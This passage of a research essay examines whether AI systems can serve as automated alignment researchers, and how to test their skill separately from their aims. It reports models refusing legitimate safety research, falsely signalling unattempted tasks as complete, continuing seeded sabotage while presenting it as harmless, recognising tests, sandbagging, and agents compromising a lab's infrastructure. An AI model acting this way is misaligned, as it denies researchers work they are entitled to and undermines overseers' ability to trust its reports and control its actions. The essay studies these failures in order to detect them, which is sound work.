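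Some refusals also seem to have been misjudgements. The early Opus 4.5 refused less when it could reason before answering, and sometimes concluded that it was overthinking the implications. When working without a user, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often signalled that a task was complete when they had not attempted it. They occasionally reconsidered and did the work after two or three automatic messages asking them to continue. An automated laboratory that checked only for the completion signal would have counted the unattempted tasks as done.

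The researchers encountered the same behaviour in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text for the study because the research involved deception. It also refused to edit transcripts until a researcher wrote a page explaining why the project was important. Opus 4.5 refused even with that explanation.

These results date from November 2025, and the picture had changed by April 2026. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* found almost no refusals by pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own test, Opus 4.7 refused 33% of simulated safety research tasks, compared with 88% for Opus 4.6, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports. The two tests may have used slightly different versions of Opus 4.7, but they more likely differed because of their tasks, so we should be wary of treating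 a refusal rate as a fixed property of a model. Both tests do suggest that newer models refuse less, so developers can probably reduce refusals without having to teach the models more about research.

### Looking for sabotage

Souly and colleagues designed their scenarios mainly to test whether the models would accept safety research and then secretly do it badly. An AI judge flagged a few cases. The researchers read some of these, and all the ones they read were false alarms, mostly because the model had reasonably justified a choice that wasn't the best one.

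For the April 2026 evaluation, UK AISI expanded the set to 297 scenarios, in which Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and early versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had to complete whole tasks without human help. It again found no unprompted sabotage. If the scenarios were 297 independent samples of real work, this result would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true sabotage rate of up to about 1%, or about 1,000 cases in 100,000 research tasks. The scenarios are not samples of real work, so this limit could be too high or too low.

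A more serious limitation is that the models may have known they were being tested. In the earlier study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the early Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. Models that mentioned a test often went on to treat the situation as real, so a mention does not show that they acted on the suspicion.

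Souly and colleagues also showed the models pairs of transcripts and asked which one came from a test. When the simulated work was ordinary coding, even the best model was right only 62% of the time. The models did much better when one transcript came from the sabotage scenarios, often because the task seemed unusually sensitive and important. This is hard to fix, since a test of sabotage needs a task worth sabotaging. All the models in the April 2026 evaluation could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. A model that would spoil research only when confident it wouldn't be caught could pass all of these tests.

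UK AISI therefore added a test of whether a model would continue sabotage that was already under way. The evaluators used another model to produce a realistic attempt at sabotage, cut it off partway, and gave it to the tested model as its own previous work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning mentioned sabotage but its output presented the work as harmless. The figure was 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and UK AISI doesn't know why.

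It is unclear whether continuing the sabotage reflects a model's aims. Greenblatt observes that models tend to go along with whatever they find in earlier work, including misconduct, so some may have continued the sabotage much as they would continue any unfinished document. Continuing sabotage is still a practical risk, because one agent in an automated laboratory may take over work from another. The concealment is harder to explain this way, though Mythos Preview was continuing a story in which concealment made sense.

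Outside these tests, the evidence is thinner. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies in which frontier models acting as autonomous agents sabotaged code and mislabelled material. Greenblatt has heard that an earlier Anthropic model made up bad reasons why a particular line of safety research was unhelpful, apparently because it disliked the research. He tried once to reproduce this on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and couldn't obviously do so. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports "no new concerning alignment properties".

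A laboratory that found a subtle flaw in an agent's safety research would still have to work out whether the agent was sabotaging the research or just trying to look successful. An agent trying to look successful should produce flaws wherever the work is hard to check, including in capabilities research. An agent working against alignment research in particular should do worse on alignment projects than on capabilities projects that are equally difficult and equally hard to check. UK AISI's scenarios compare refusals across research purposes in this way, but nobody has yet found enough sabotage to make the same comparison.

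## What published definitions of an automated alignment researcher require

Companies have begun to set dates for automating AI research, and to do that they have to define an AI researcher. Their definitions are evidence of whether they act on the view that alignment and capabilities research require the same skills. A company that accepts this view can define the researcher by skill alone and then assign it to alignment, while one that rejects it would have to add abilities that only alignment needs. Either might also specify what the system must be trying to do and how closely people must supervise it. Companies write such statements partly to attract staff and reassure the public, so how they allocate computing power is also worth checking.

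### Definitions written for alignment

In March 2022, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He borrowed the business term for the simplest version of a product worth using, and meant a "sufficiently aligned AI system that accelerates alignment research", so that people could align more capable systems. The system has to be more capable than those of 2022, but it does not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work faster than they do and try many things at once.

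The aim condition is modest too. Leike requires only that the system sometimes tell people something helpful, not that it be fully aligned or tell them everything it knows. A system that sandbagged much of the time could therefore qualify. He accepts this because he finds it much easier to judge an alignment idea than to think of one, and he expects people to pick the best of a hundred ideas from a model, or of a million. If 99 ideas in a hundred are useless, people lose only the time it takes to reject them.

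This works only if people can recognise the good idea. Leike replies that if they can't do so even with AI assistance, they won't be able to adopt good proposals from other people either. That is true, but errors in an AI system's proposals may be harder to spot, for the reasons that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives.

Leike also observed that people doing empirical alignment research spend most of their time on work that resembles ordinary machine learning, and he counted this as a drawback of his plan. If the skills overlap that much, a system that speeds up alignment research may be very similar to one that speeds up capabilities research even more.

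OpenAI adopted a similar plan as a company goal in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, announced a team that would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence. That phrase specifies the system's skill level and subject, while the plan for building it covers its aim and supervision. The team would use other AI systems to help judge the system's work during training, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to confirm that the team's methods detected them.

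OpenAI recruited human researchers on the view that alignment and capabilities research require the same skills. It called aligning superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and invited successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to switch to it.

Leike held something like the view that alignment and capabilities research take the same skills when it came to running experiments, but not when it came to choosing them. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he sorted the automated researcher's tasks into two groups. One group looks like ordinary machine learning, such as setting up experiments, running them and looking at the results. The other includes deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight, or what to do next after finishing a paper. Leike expected the wider field to automate the ordinary work and thought his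 team's job was to automate the rest. He asked how much would be left for the alignment group if the two fields are so similar, and thought there was a lot, because alignment is still vague and experts disagree about the most promising directions.

He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. If people do only 1% of the work and the rest takes none of their time, each person can produce 100 times as much. But if people have to check the automated work, and checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, they spend 1% of the original time on their own tasks and 9.9% on checking, so they produce only about nine times as much. The value of an automated researcher therefore depends heavily on how much supervision it needs.

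Leike's most important condition was trust. He told Filan that the goal was a useful researcher that OpenAI would trust as "aligned enough to hand off these tasks to", not the most capable one possible. To get that trust, he was willing to train the system on small steps that people could judge, even if training it on final results would produce a stronger researcher. A chatbot made weaker in this way might lose customers, but an automated researcher only has to be useful to its own laboratory.

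Carlsmith uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" but sets a higher standard of skill. He defines it as AI labour that "safely performs all the cognitive tasks involved in alignment research" at least as well as top human experts. A system that only made human researchers faster would meet Leike's definition but not Carlsmith's.

Carlsmith's definition includes the word "safely", but it allows either a good aim or good supervision to make the work safe. One route he considers is to get safe research of this quality out of systems that are scheming. He finds this quite scary and thinks it would probably take strong methods for judging the research itself.

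Carlsmith also separates having an alignment MVP from "hand-off", when people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring that the research is safe and good. An alignment MVP might still depend on human supervision, and in principle so might a system well above human level. Supervision needn't slow the research down, because people could evaluate the work as it appears and step in only if they find a problem. While people are checking effectively, they may notice a bad aim from the work, but after hand-off nobody is checking, so the laboratory needs to have been right about the system's aim already.

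### Definitions written for AI research in general

OpenAI's later goals are not specifically about alignment. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, chief executive Sam Altman said in October 2025 that the company could plausibly have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built a "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person days. The definition sets conditions only on skill and supervision, so a system that could do nothing except make training cheaper would qualify. The words "well-defined" exclude most fuzzy tasks. People still set the research priorities and judge which results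 to pursue, and over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, which is meant to advance "deep learning and alignment" under human supervision. It says this researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". This is close to the view that alignment and capabilities research require the same skills, since it implies that a laboratory could build a general AI researcher and then choose its purpose. But OpenAI also warns that alignment may not keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

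On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. About seven weeks later it announced the research intern. The incident and the announcement are compatible because the definition of the intern doesn't specify an aim, and a system can do well-defined research under direction and still misbehave.

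Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a measure of AI's share of the work in AI research and development (R&D). Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic describes the AI as leading. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D was at AL4, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above.

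The levels describe how work is divided between people and Claude, so the figure can rise because Claude gets better or because people decide to direct it less. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic worked out the figures from Slack messages and other internal records. Those records would show who did the work, but not whether anyone else could have done it.

Most of the monitoring is automatic too. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to people.

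Anthropic's AI R&D threshold has a different purpose, as part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about dangerous capabilities. It concerns "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that research done by AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

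METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. This is a good reason to track the speed of research as well as whether people are still involved. But METR's estimate is about progress in capabilities, and a model could double the speed of that progress by finding more efficient ways to train models, without doing any alignment research.

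| Definition | Skill | Aim | Supervision | Names alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike's minimal viable product (2022) | Speeds up alignment research | "Sufficiently aligned" | People pick out the good ideas | Yes |
| OpenAI's automated alignment researcher (2023) | Roughly human level | In Leike's explanation, aligned enough to trust with the tasks | People judge the work with AI help | Yes |
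| Carlsmith's alignment MVP | Every cognitive task in alignment research, at the level of top experts | Not required separately if the work is safe | May still be necessary | Yes |
| OpenAI's research intern (2026) | Well-defined tasks, some taking a researcher days | None | Human direction | No |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher (planned for 2028) | Advances AI research | None | Human supervision | Yes, with deep learning |
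| Anthropic's AI R&D threshold | Speeds up AI research dramatically | None | None | No |
| Anthropic's "leads" level, AL4 | Most of a task from a high-level prompt | None | A person supervises | No |

Only the definitions written for alignment mention aim. The more recent company definitions are based on what an AI researcher can do and how much help it needs. The companies worry about their models' aims, but they treat this as a separate safety problem.

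### The model, the instruction and the laboratory

An agent, its project and the laboratory running it may each have a different aim. Suppose a project's aim is to make a chatbot more honest. The agent may only be trying to score well on the honesty test, and the laboratory may have ordered the work only because it can't release its next product until the chatbot passes. Any of these three aims could be the one that makes the system an automated alignment researcher.

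Leike's phrase "aligned enough" describes the model. In OpenAI's 2023 goal, "alignment" describes the instructions that the researcher would receive. OpenAI has more recently said that an AI researcher "can also be" an alignment researcher, so whether it is one depends on the instructions the laboratory gives it.

Suppose a model always does the research it is told to do, as well as it can. If the same-skills view is right, this model is an alignment researcher when given an alignment task and a capabilities researcher when given a capabilities task, though its own aim is the same in both cases. Whether the laboratory has an automated alignment researcher in any important sense then depends on how much of the model's labour goes to alignment. The laboratory could reach the milestone by reassigning its agents to alignment, and lose it by moving them back. A motivational milestone would then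 reflect the laboratory's motivation at least as much as the model's.

Leike told Filan that if automation benefits alignment and capabilities researchers equally, alignment gains more because fewer people work on it. Whether that is true depends on what "equally" means. Suppose 1,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on alignment. If each field receives 1,000 AI researchers as good as the human ones, the ratio between the fields falls from 10 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. If automation instead makes every person ten times as productive, the ratio stays at 10 to 1. It also stays the same in a laboratory that gives out AI labour in proportion to the size of its existing teams.

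Carlsmith lists underinvestment among the ways to fail even with an alignment MVP. A laboratory could have a system that does excellent, safe alignment research but give it too little computing power, time or leadership attention.

### How much computing power has gone to alignment

In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. This was a fixed amount of computing power, so if OpenAI's total had grown tenfold over those years, the pledged amount would have been 2% of the new total.

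In May 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never got the promised resources, citing people familiar with its work. According to Quartz's summary of the report, OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, and the team's budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI had disbanded the team the week before Kahn's report, after Leike and Sutskever resigned. Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* report that the team got around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

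The first of these reports relies on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. The pledge was also for the problem as a whole, and OpenAI expected other teams to contribute, so the team's share may understate what the company devoted to it. Even so, 1–2% would be far below the pledge. The shortage was in the resources the company chose to provide. The definition of an automated alignment researcher had not changed, and nobody had shown that the team lacked skill or that its models were unwilling.

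Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI R&D in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. The share was about 12% for AI R&D driven by AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work, so the share for alignment alone may be lower.

The 12% is the closest of these figures to a share of AI labour. It suggests that Anthropic's agents used relatively more of their computing power on safety than the rest of its R&D did. That may be weak evidence of priorities, because a few very large training runs could use most of the computing power elsewhere. As Raj reports, Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of people's time while using less computing power than training a frontier model. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude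 now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company considers both shares conservative, and that laboratories have no standard method for calculating them. The figures also cover a single week. We can't use them to compare Anthropic with OpenAI in 2023, whose reported share was for one team.

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Its figures don't show how much of this work is on alignment, because OpenAI sorts it into phases such as designing, building and analysing, which are much the same in alignment and capabilities research.

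OpenAI also reports that in the week after it tightened security around GPT-6 Astra in August, the computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. OpenAI concludes that computing power will naturally move to other uses, so we shouldn't assume that slowing down one kind of capabilities research will release resources for alignment.

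IFP, a US policy think tank, proposes a policy that would set thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources either to spreading AI applications or to making further automation safer. Since a company could choose applications, even this plan does not guarantee more alignment research.

### Trusting the researcher before it has done the research

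A laboratory wants an automated alignment researcher because it doesn't know how to align very capable AI systems. If the researcher has to be aligned, the laboratory must solve part of that problem, and know that it has, before it can rely on the researcher's help. Filan asked Leike whether any problems would be left for such a researcher to solve once the team had aligned it.

Leaving aim out of the definition does not avoid this circle. The laboratory could then call a system an automated alignment researcher without trusting it, but it would still have to decide whether to use the system's results. Anthropic says that if its models are misaligned in a way that leads them to sabotage or sandbag, it will at best lose a great deal by being unable to trust its best tools, and at worst trust them and fail to notice the sabotage.

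The usual reply is that a laboratory can start with limited trust. Leike thought a roughly human-level researcher would be easier to align than a superintelligence. Its work would not be wildly different from what people do, so improved versions of existing training methods might be enough. It would also only need to behave well on alignment research. A superintelligence would have to behave well on everything, and people would want much more confidence in it. The human-level researcher would first work out how to align a somewhat better version of itself, which would then take on harder problems.

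Carlsmith adds that building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the MVP. This is a good reason to try building the MVP, but it doesn't show that doing so is feasible.

How much people need to trust an agent depends on its work. An agent that trains out sycophancy requires little trust if people check its code and test the result on new data, but one that decides whether its successor is safe requires far more. Leike hoped to keep the tasks small so that the system would never need long-term goals. Filan objected that even suggesting the next experiment requires a view of the whole problem. Leike answered that the laboratory could supply the broader goals in the prompt, and that a person could judge whether the system's suggestions looked better than their own. This may avoid giving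 the system long-term goals, but it relies on human judgement of fuzzy tasks, where Bowkis and colleagues expect supervision to fail.

*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* rejects the whole plan. It argues that companies that intend to have slightly superhuman AI align superintelligence are admitting that they can't solve the problem themselves and are relying on a method nobody has used. The first charge is too strong, because a company may want automated help because it has too few people. Leike gave this reason in 2022, when his team had more promising ideas than people to pursue them. The second is harder to answer, because a company that doesn't know how difficult the problem is also doesn't know how much trust is enough.

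Bowkis and colleagues require at minimum that the first agent in their chain, Agent 0, is not scheming. They do not count as scheming isolated misconduct such as exploiting flaws in a reward. An agent that sometimes cheats on its tests, as current models do, could therefore still start the chain. This condition is much weaker than alignment in Christiano's sense, because an agent that wants high scores is not always trying to do what the laboratory wants.

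The condition is weak, but the laboratory still needs evidence beyond Agent 0's word that the system meets it. UK AISI's search for sabotage is that kind of evidence, though a scheming model that recognised the tests could have passed them.

The requirement also becomes stricter after the first step. If Agent 1 is going to do alignment research too, Bowkis and colleagues require the laboratory to estimate both the chance that it isn't scheming and whether people will be able to assess its research well enough to judge Agent 2. Small chances of error add up over many steps. If each of ten assessments has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%.

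In one outline of the plan, agents take on the main responsibility for the research once they outperform humans at all relevant alignment tasks. This is a condition on skill, and on fuzzy tasks the laboratory would have to compare agents with humans without a reliable way to grade the work of either.

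## How to test skill and aim separately

If alignment and capabilities research require the same skills, an evaluator who knows that a system does well at capabilities research only has to find out whether it uses those skills on alignment. If the skills differ, the evaluator has to measure alignment skill directly and test aim separately.

The view may also be partly right, if the two fields need the same skills for running experiments but different skills for interpreting the results. A capabilities score would then be a good guide to how well a system runs alignment experiments but a poor guide to how well it interprets them, so the evaluator would have to report the two separately.

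Since nobody knows which of these is true, a good test should not assume any of them. A design with five parts would serve in all three cases:

1. The system attempts matched pairs of alignment and capabilities tasks.
2. Human researchers attempt the same pairs.
3. The system attempts them again after the strongest elicitation available.
4. On some tasks, the system chooses its own research question.
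5. Some tasks have results that nobody can grade at the time.

### Building the pairs

The two tasks in a pair should be as alike as possible in everything but their subject. They should take about the same amount of time, allow the same tools and computing power, and give the system the same kind of feedback. For example, one task might be to make a small model flatter its users less often, and the other to make the same model better at school mathematics. In a less closely matched pair, one task might be to explain why training on insecure code makes a model misbehave more generally, and the other to explain why some training method makes a model better at programming.

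An evaluator can also keep the work the same and change only its stated purpose. Souly and colleagues came close when they gave models the same research activities for safety projects and for ordinary ones. A stricter version would ask for the same product twice, such as 200 questions that a model ought to decline because it lacks the information. The stated purpose would be to make a model more honest in one run and to raise its score on an exam that penalises wrong answers in the other. Experts should grade both sets without knowing which is which. If the system writes good questions for the exam and poor ones for honesty, a lack of skill can't explain the difference.

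Paired tasks can become less alike during a test. Souly and colleagues had another model play the user, and at first they told it to look for misalignment. That model sometimes made ordinary tasks look suspicious. For instance, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching the model to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, which the tested models sometimes refused. The researchers had to add a version of the test without the instruction to look for misalignment.

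Matching also favours the same-skills view a little. An evaluator can pair an alignment task only with a similar capabilities task, so the pairs leave out alignment research with no close counterpart, such as judging whether a model's good behaviour would survive a real chance to do serious harm. People who reject the same-skills view think the skills differ most on tasks like that. The evaluator should therefore list the alignment tasks they could not pair and not treat a result on the pairs as a result on the whole field.

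### The human baseline

If people also do worse on the alignment tasks, those tasks may simply be harder. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems build and improve AI agents, is a useful model for collecting human scores. Two people attempted each task independently, with a soft limit of four hours, the same scoring as the agent, and conditions as similar as the researchers could manage. Human and agent scores were strongly correlated across tasks (about 0.81, where the maximum is 1), which is some evidence that human results are a fair guide to how hard a task is for an agent.

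The people in that test could use an AI coding assistant, so the baseline measured people working with AI. Anyone evaluating research skill should decide beforehand whether to compare against people with or without an assistant, because an assistant might help people more with capabilities tasks than with alignment tasks.

If the human baseline consists entirely of capabilities researchers, a gap between their results on alignment and capabilities tasks might only show that they have read less about alignment. A better baseline would have both capabilities and alignment researchers attempt both tasks in every pair. This would also test the same-skills view on people, since that view implies that capabilities researchers who have learned the background should do about as well on the alignment tasks as alignment researchers.

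The people and the AI system should get the same number of attempts. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, only the agents could revise their methods. Results can also vary widely between runs. On one task in *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research problems, the average score was about 31, plus or minus 37, while the best of three runs scored about 80. Reporting only the best run would overstate how well the agent usually performs.

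### A worked example

Suppose a system attempts 40 pairs of tasks and solves 24 of the capabilities tasks (60%) and 17 of the alignment tasks (42.5%). The gap of 17.5 percentage points looks large.

If we treat the two sets of tasks as independent samples, the standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40 + 0.425 × 0.575 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.11

or about 11 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 39 points. A system that was equally good at both kinds of task would produce a gap at least this big, in one direction or the other, about one time in nine. The evaluator has therefore not established that there is a gap at all.

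If the true success rates are 60% and 42.5%, the evaluator would need about 124 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Running the same 40 tasks again would give a more precise score on those tasks but wouldn't show whether the system would do as well on others.

Good matching can let a smaller test detect a difference. Suppose the system solves both tasks in 16 of the 40 pairs, neither task in 15, only the capabilities task in eight, and only the alignment task in one. If the two kinds of task were equally hard for it, a split at least as lopsided as eight to one would happen only about 4% of the time. If instead it solves only the capabilities task in 12 pairs and only the alignment task in five, the totals are still 24 and 17, but a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance about 14% of the time. The calculation for independent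 samples is safer for planning, because the evaluator won't know how well the pairs match until the results are in.

Comparing the system with people takes even more tasks. To show that the system has a 17.5-point gap and people have none, the evaluator has to measure two gaps, each with its own error. By the same method, that takes roughly 250 tasks of each kind. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, one human attempt at all 500 tasks would cost $600,000 if each task took eight hours. A laboratory could afford this, but most academic groups could not, and I suspect that is one reason nobody has run such a test.

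### Reading the gap

Suppose now that the evaluator has run enough tasks to be confident that the gap is real. For simplicity, the table keeps the scores out of 40. The system scores 24 and 17 on its first run in every row.

| What the evaluator finds | People (capabilities, alignment) | System after elicitation (capabilities, alignment) | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People show the gap too | 27, 20 | 25, 18 | The alignment tasks were harder |
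| Elicitation closes the gap | 25, 24 | 26, 25 | The system wasn't trying, or nobody had drawn the ability out |
| Neither happens | 25, 24 | 25, 18 | The system lacks a skill that the alignment tasks need |

**People show the gap too.** The alignment tasks may be harder, but that doesn't settle whether they need different skills. They may need more of the same skill, or a skill that both the people and the system lack. The system could also be holding back by about as much as the tasks are harder for people, though to do this on purpose it would need the human scores or an estimate of them. Elicitation can partially check for this. If it raises the system's alignment score well above the human one but doesn't do the same for its capabilities score, difficulty was not the whole explanation.

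If elicitation closes the gap, the system evidently had the ability or was very close to having it. But the result doesn't distinguish a system that was withholding its best work from one that had never seen what good alignment research looks like. Changing only the stated purpose of the work helps separate these explanations. If the gap appears only when the system believes the work is for alignment, aim is the likelier explanation. Elicitation may also teach the system something new, so the evaluator should fix the amount of extra training in advance and apply the same amount to both halves.

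If neither happens, the natural explanation is a lack of skill, but that assumes the elicitation was good enough. The system could have resisted it, or the examples might have been poor. Poor examples are more likely in alignment than in capabilities research, because there is less excellent work to train on. An evaluator who finds the same gap with several methods of elicitation can be more confident in that explanation, though never certain.

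Results will often be mixed. People might show a gap of eight points and elicitation might close another five, leaving a few points unexplained. Finding no gap doesn't rule out holding back, since a system that held back equally on both halves would show none. Its scores would look suspiciously low only if the evaluator had another reason to expect better, such as the system's record on ordinary programming work.

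### Whether training recovers withheld ability

The elicitation run is informative only if training can bring out an ability that a system is deliberately withholding. The evidence that it can is fairly encouraging for short tasks with clear answers. This evidence comes from models that researchers have made to underperform on purpose, so that the researchers know how much ability there is to recover.

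In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found that training on a few high-quality examples was often enough to recover a hidden ability in full. They warn that this may be unreliable when good examples aren't available, as might happen if the model is more capable than the people writing them. An automated alignment researcher more skilled than its examiners would present this problem.

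In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and an opposing team had to work out which. The second team classified one of the five correctly when it could only question the models and inspect their internal workings, and two when it could also train them. But training on a single correct example restored full performance in every model that was holding back, provided that the example came from the same kind of task.

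Training sometimes improved honest models too. Two gained about 10 points, more than half of the 17.5-point gap in the worked example. The size of an improvement was also a poor guide to how much a model had been withholding. One model holding back about 13 points on a test gained about 35 from training. So an evaluator who sees elicitation raise a score can't conclude that the system was sandbagging, or tell how much it was holding back. Taylor and colleagues suggest that removing sandbagging may be more practical than detecting it. Removing it would be enough for a laboratory that only wants good research, but not for one that needs to know what its system is trying to do.

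They also found that when a model withheld its ability on only one kind of task, training on other kinds did not recover it. This matters for the paired design because the worrying case is a system that holds back only on alignment. Training it on capabilities tasks, where good examples are plentiful, might not raise its alignment score. Taylor and colleagues add that for open-ended work like research, nobody may be able to write good example answers.

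The more recent *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested whether training still helps when the supervisor is weaker than the model. On mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, it found that combining training on examples with reinforcement learning could reliably bring out the withheld ability. According to the summary published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reinforcement learning alone almost always taught models to exploit the reward, and training on examples alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. These results depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. A model that could tell might perform well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

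*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to underperform could also resist reinforcement learning meant to bring out their ability, although training on worked examples quickly recovered it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) likewise describes training on correct examples as a strong method for recovering ability. It also notes that researchers have two established ways to study sandbagging, which are instructing a model to underperform and training it to do so.

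The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that the sandbagging in the weak supervision work may be more superficial than in a model that learned to deceive by itself. Such a model might behave differently. The article adds that the tasks took a single step, whereas a long research project offers many more chances for subtle sabotage, such as reading the wrong data file. So for now, a gap that elicitation closes is better evidence that a model was holding back than a gap that stays open is evidence that it lacks the skill.

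### Letting the system choose the question

A system that can solve the problems it is given may still be unable to decide which problems are worth solving. Kirgis and colleagues' agents struggled most when they had to decide what their results meant and what to do next. Part of the test should therefore give the system a broad subject and a budget, and let it choose its own question. The test could pair a capabilities subject, such as "make small models better at long tasks", with an alignment one, such as "make small models more honest on long tasks".

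Scoring this is harder. Experts can rank the system's proposals alongside people's without knowing who wrote which. But experts disagree about what is promising, especially in alignment, so the evaluator should also carry out a sample of the proposals and see what results they produce. Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without a researcher's idea, but this tested the choice of method more than the choice of question, because people had already chosen the faults and benchmarks.

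*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, suggests a more controlled version. An evaluator gives an agent the records of a finished research project, including meeting notes, drafts and code, up to a point partway through. The agent continues the project, and the evaluator compares its progress with the original team's. The evaluator could cut off the records at several points to get several tests of judgement from one project. The agent might make a different but equally good choice, so agreement with the team should not be the only measure.

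Letting a system choose its own research questions also gives some evidence about its aim. A system trying to look successful would probably pick low-risk questions with presentable answers. A system working against alignment research might avoid questions whose answers could expose it. Human researchers also drift towards easy questions, as Christiano complains, so the evaluator has to compare the system's choices with theirs to recognise a suspicious pattern. Even then, many innocent preferences could explain the difference.

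### Judging the work and judging its source

For some alignment research, nobody can tell at the time whether the result is right. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of evaluating such work. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, while process-focused evaluation examines whatever produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, we could try to follow its arguments, or we could look at the reputation of the professors who wrote it and at how their colleagues reviewed it. Most people would have to rely on the second method.

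We usually use both at once. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence coming from a superintelligence, which could easily invent it. A manager's review of an employee's code may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee has hidden. The review is still good enough if the manager has separate reasons to believe the employee isn't hiding anything.

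AI research is harder to evaluate than human research of the same quality. Carlsmith notes that we often have good evidence that a human colleague is mostly trying to do good work, so reviewers only have to catch honest errors. We may lack that evidence for an AI system, in which case reviewers also have to look for deliberate ones.

He describes two sources of process evidence for AI systems. The first is how their behaviour generalises. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train a system on level one and test it on level two. Success there is some reason to expect success on level three. The second is transparency, meaning methods that show what is going on inside a system. If these methods were good enough to reveal what a system was trying to do, an evaluator could know that it was doing its best even on work nobody could judge.

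Transparency of that kind would mostly settle the question of aim. It would not show that the system's best work was good enough, since a sincere researcher can still be wrong. Evidence about generalisation bears more on skill, but using it this way requires assuming that the system tries about equally hard at every level. An evaluator therefore needs both kinds of evidence.

### Substitutes for work that nobody can grade

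An evaluator can practise on tasks that only some people find hard to grade. Bowkis and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

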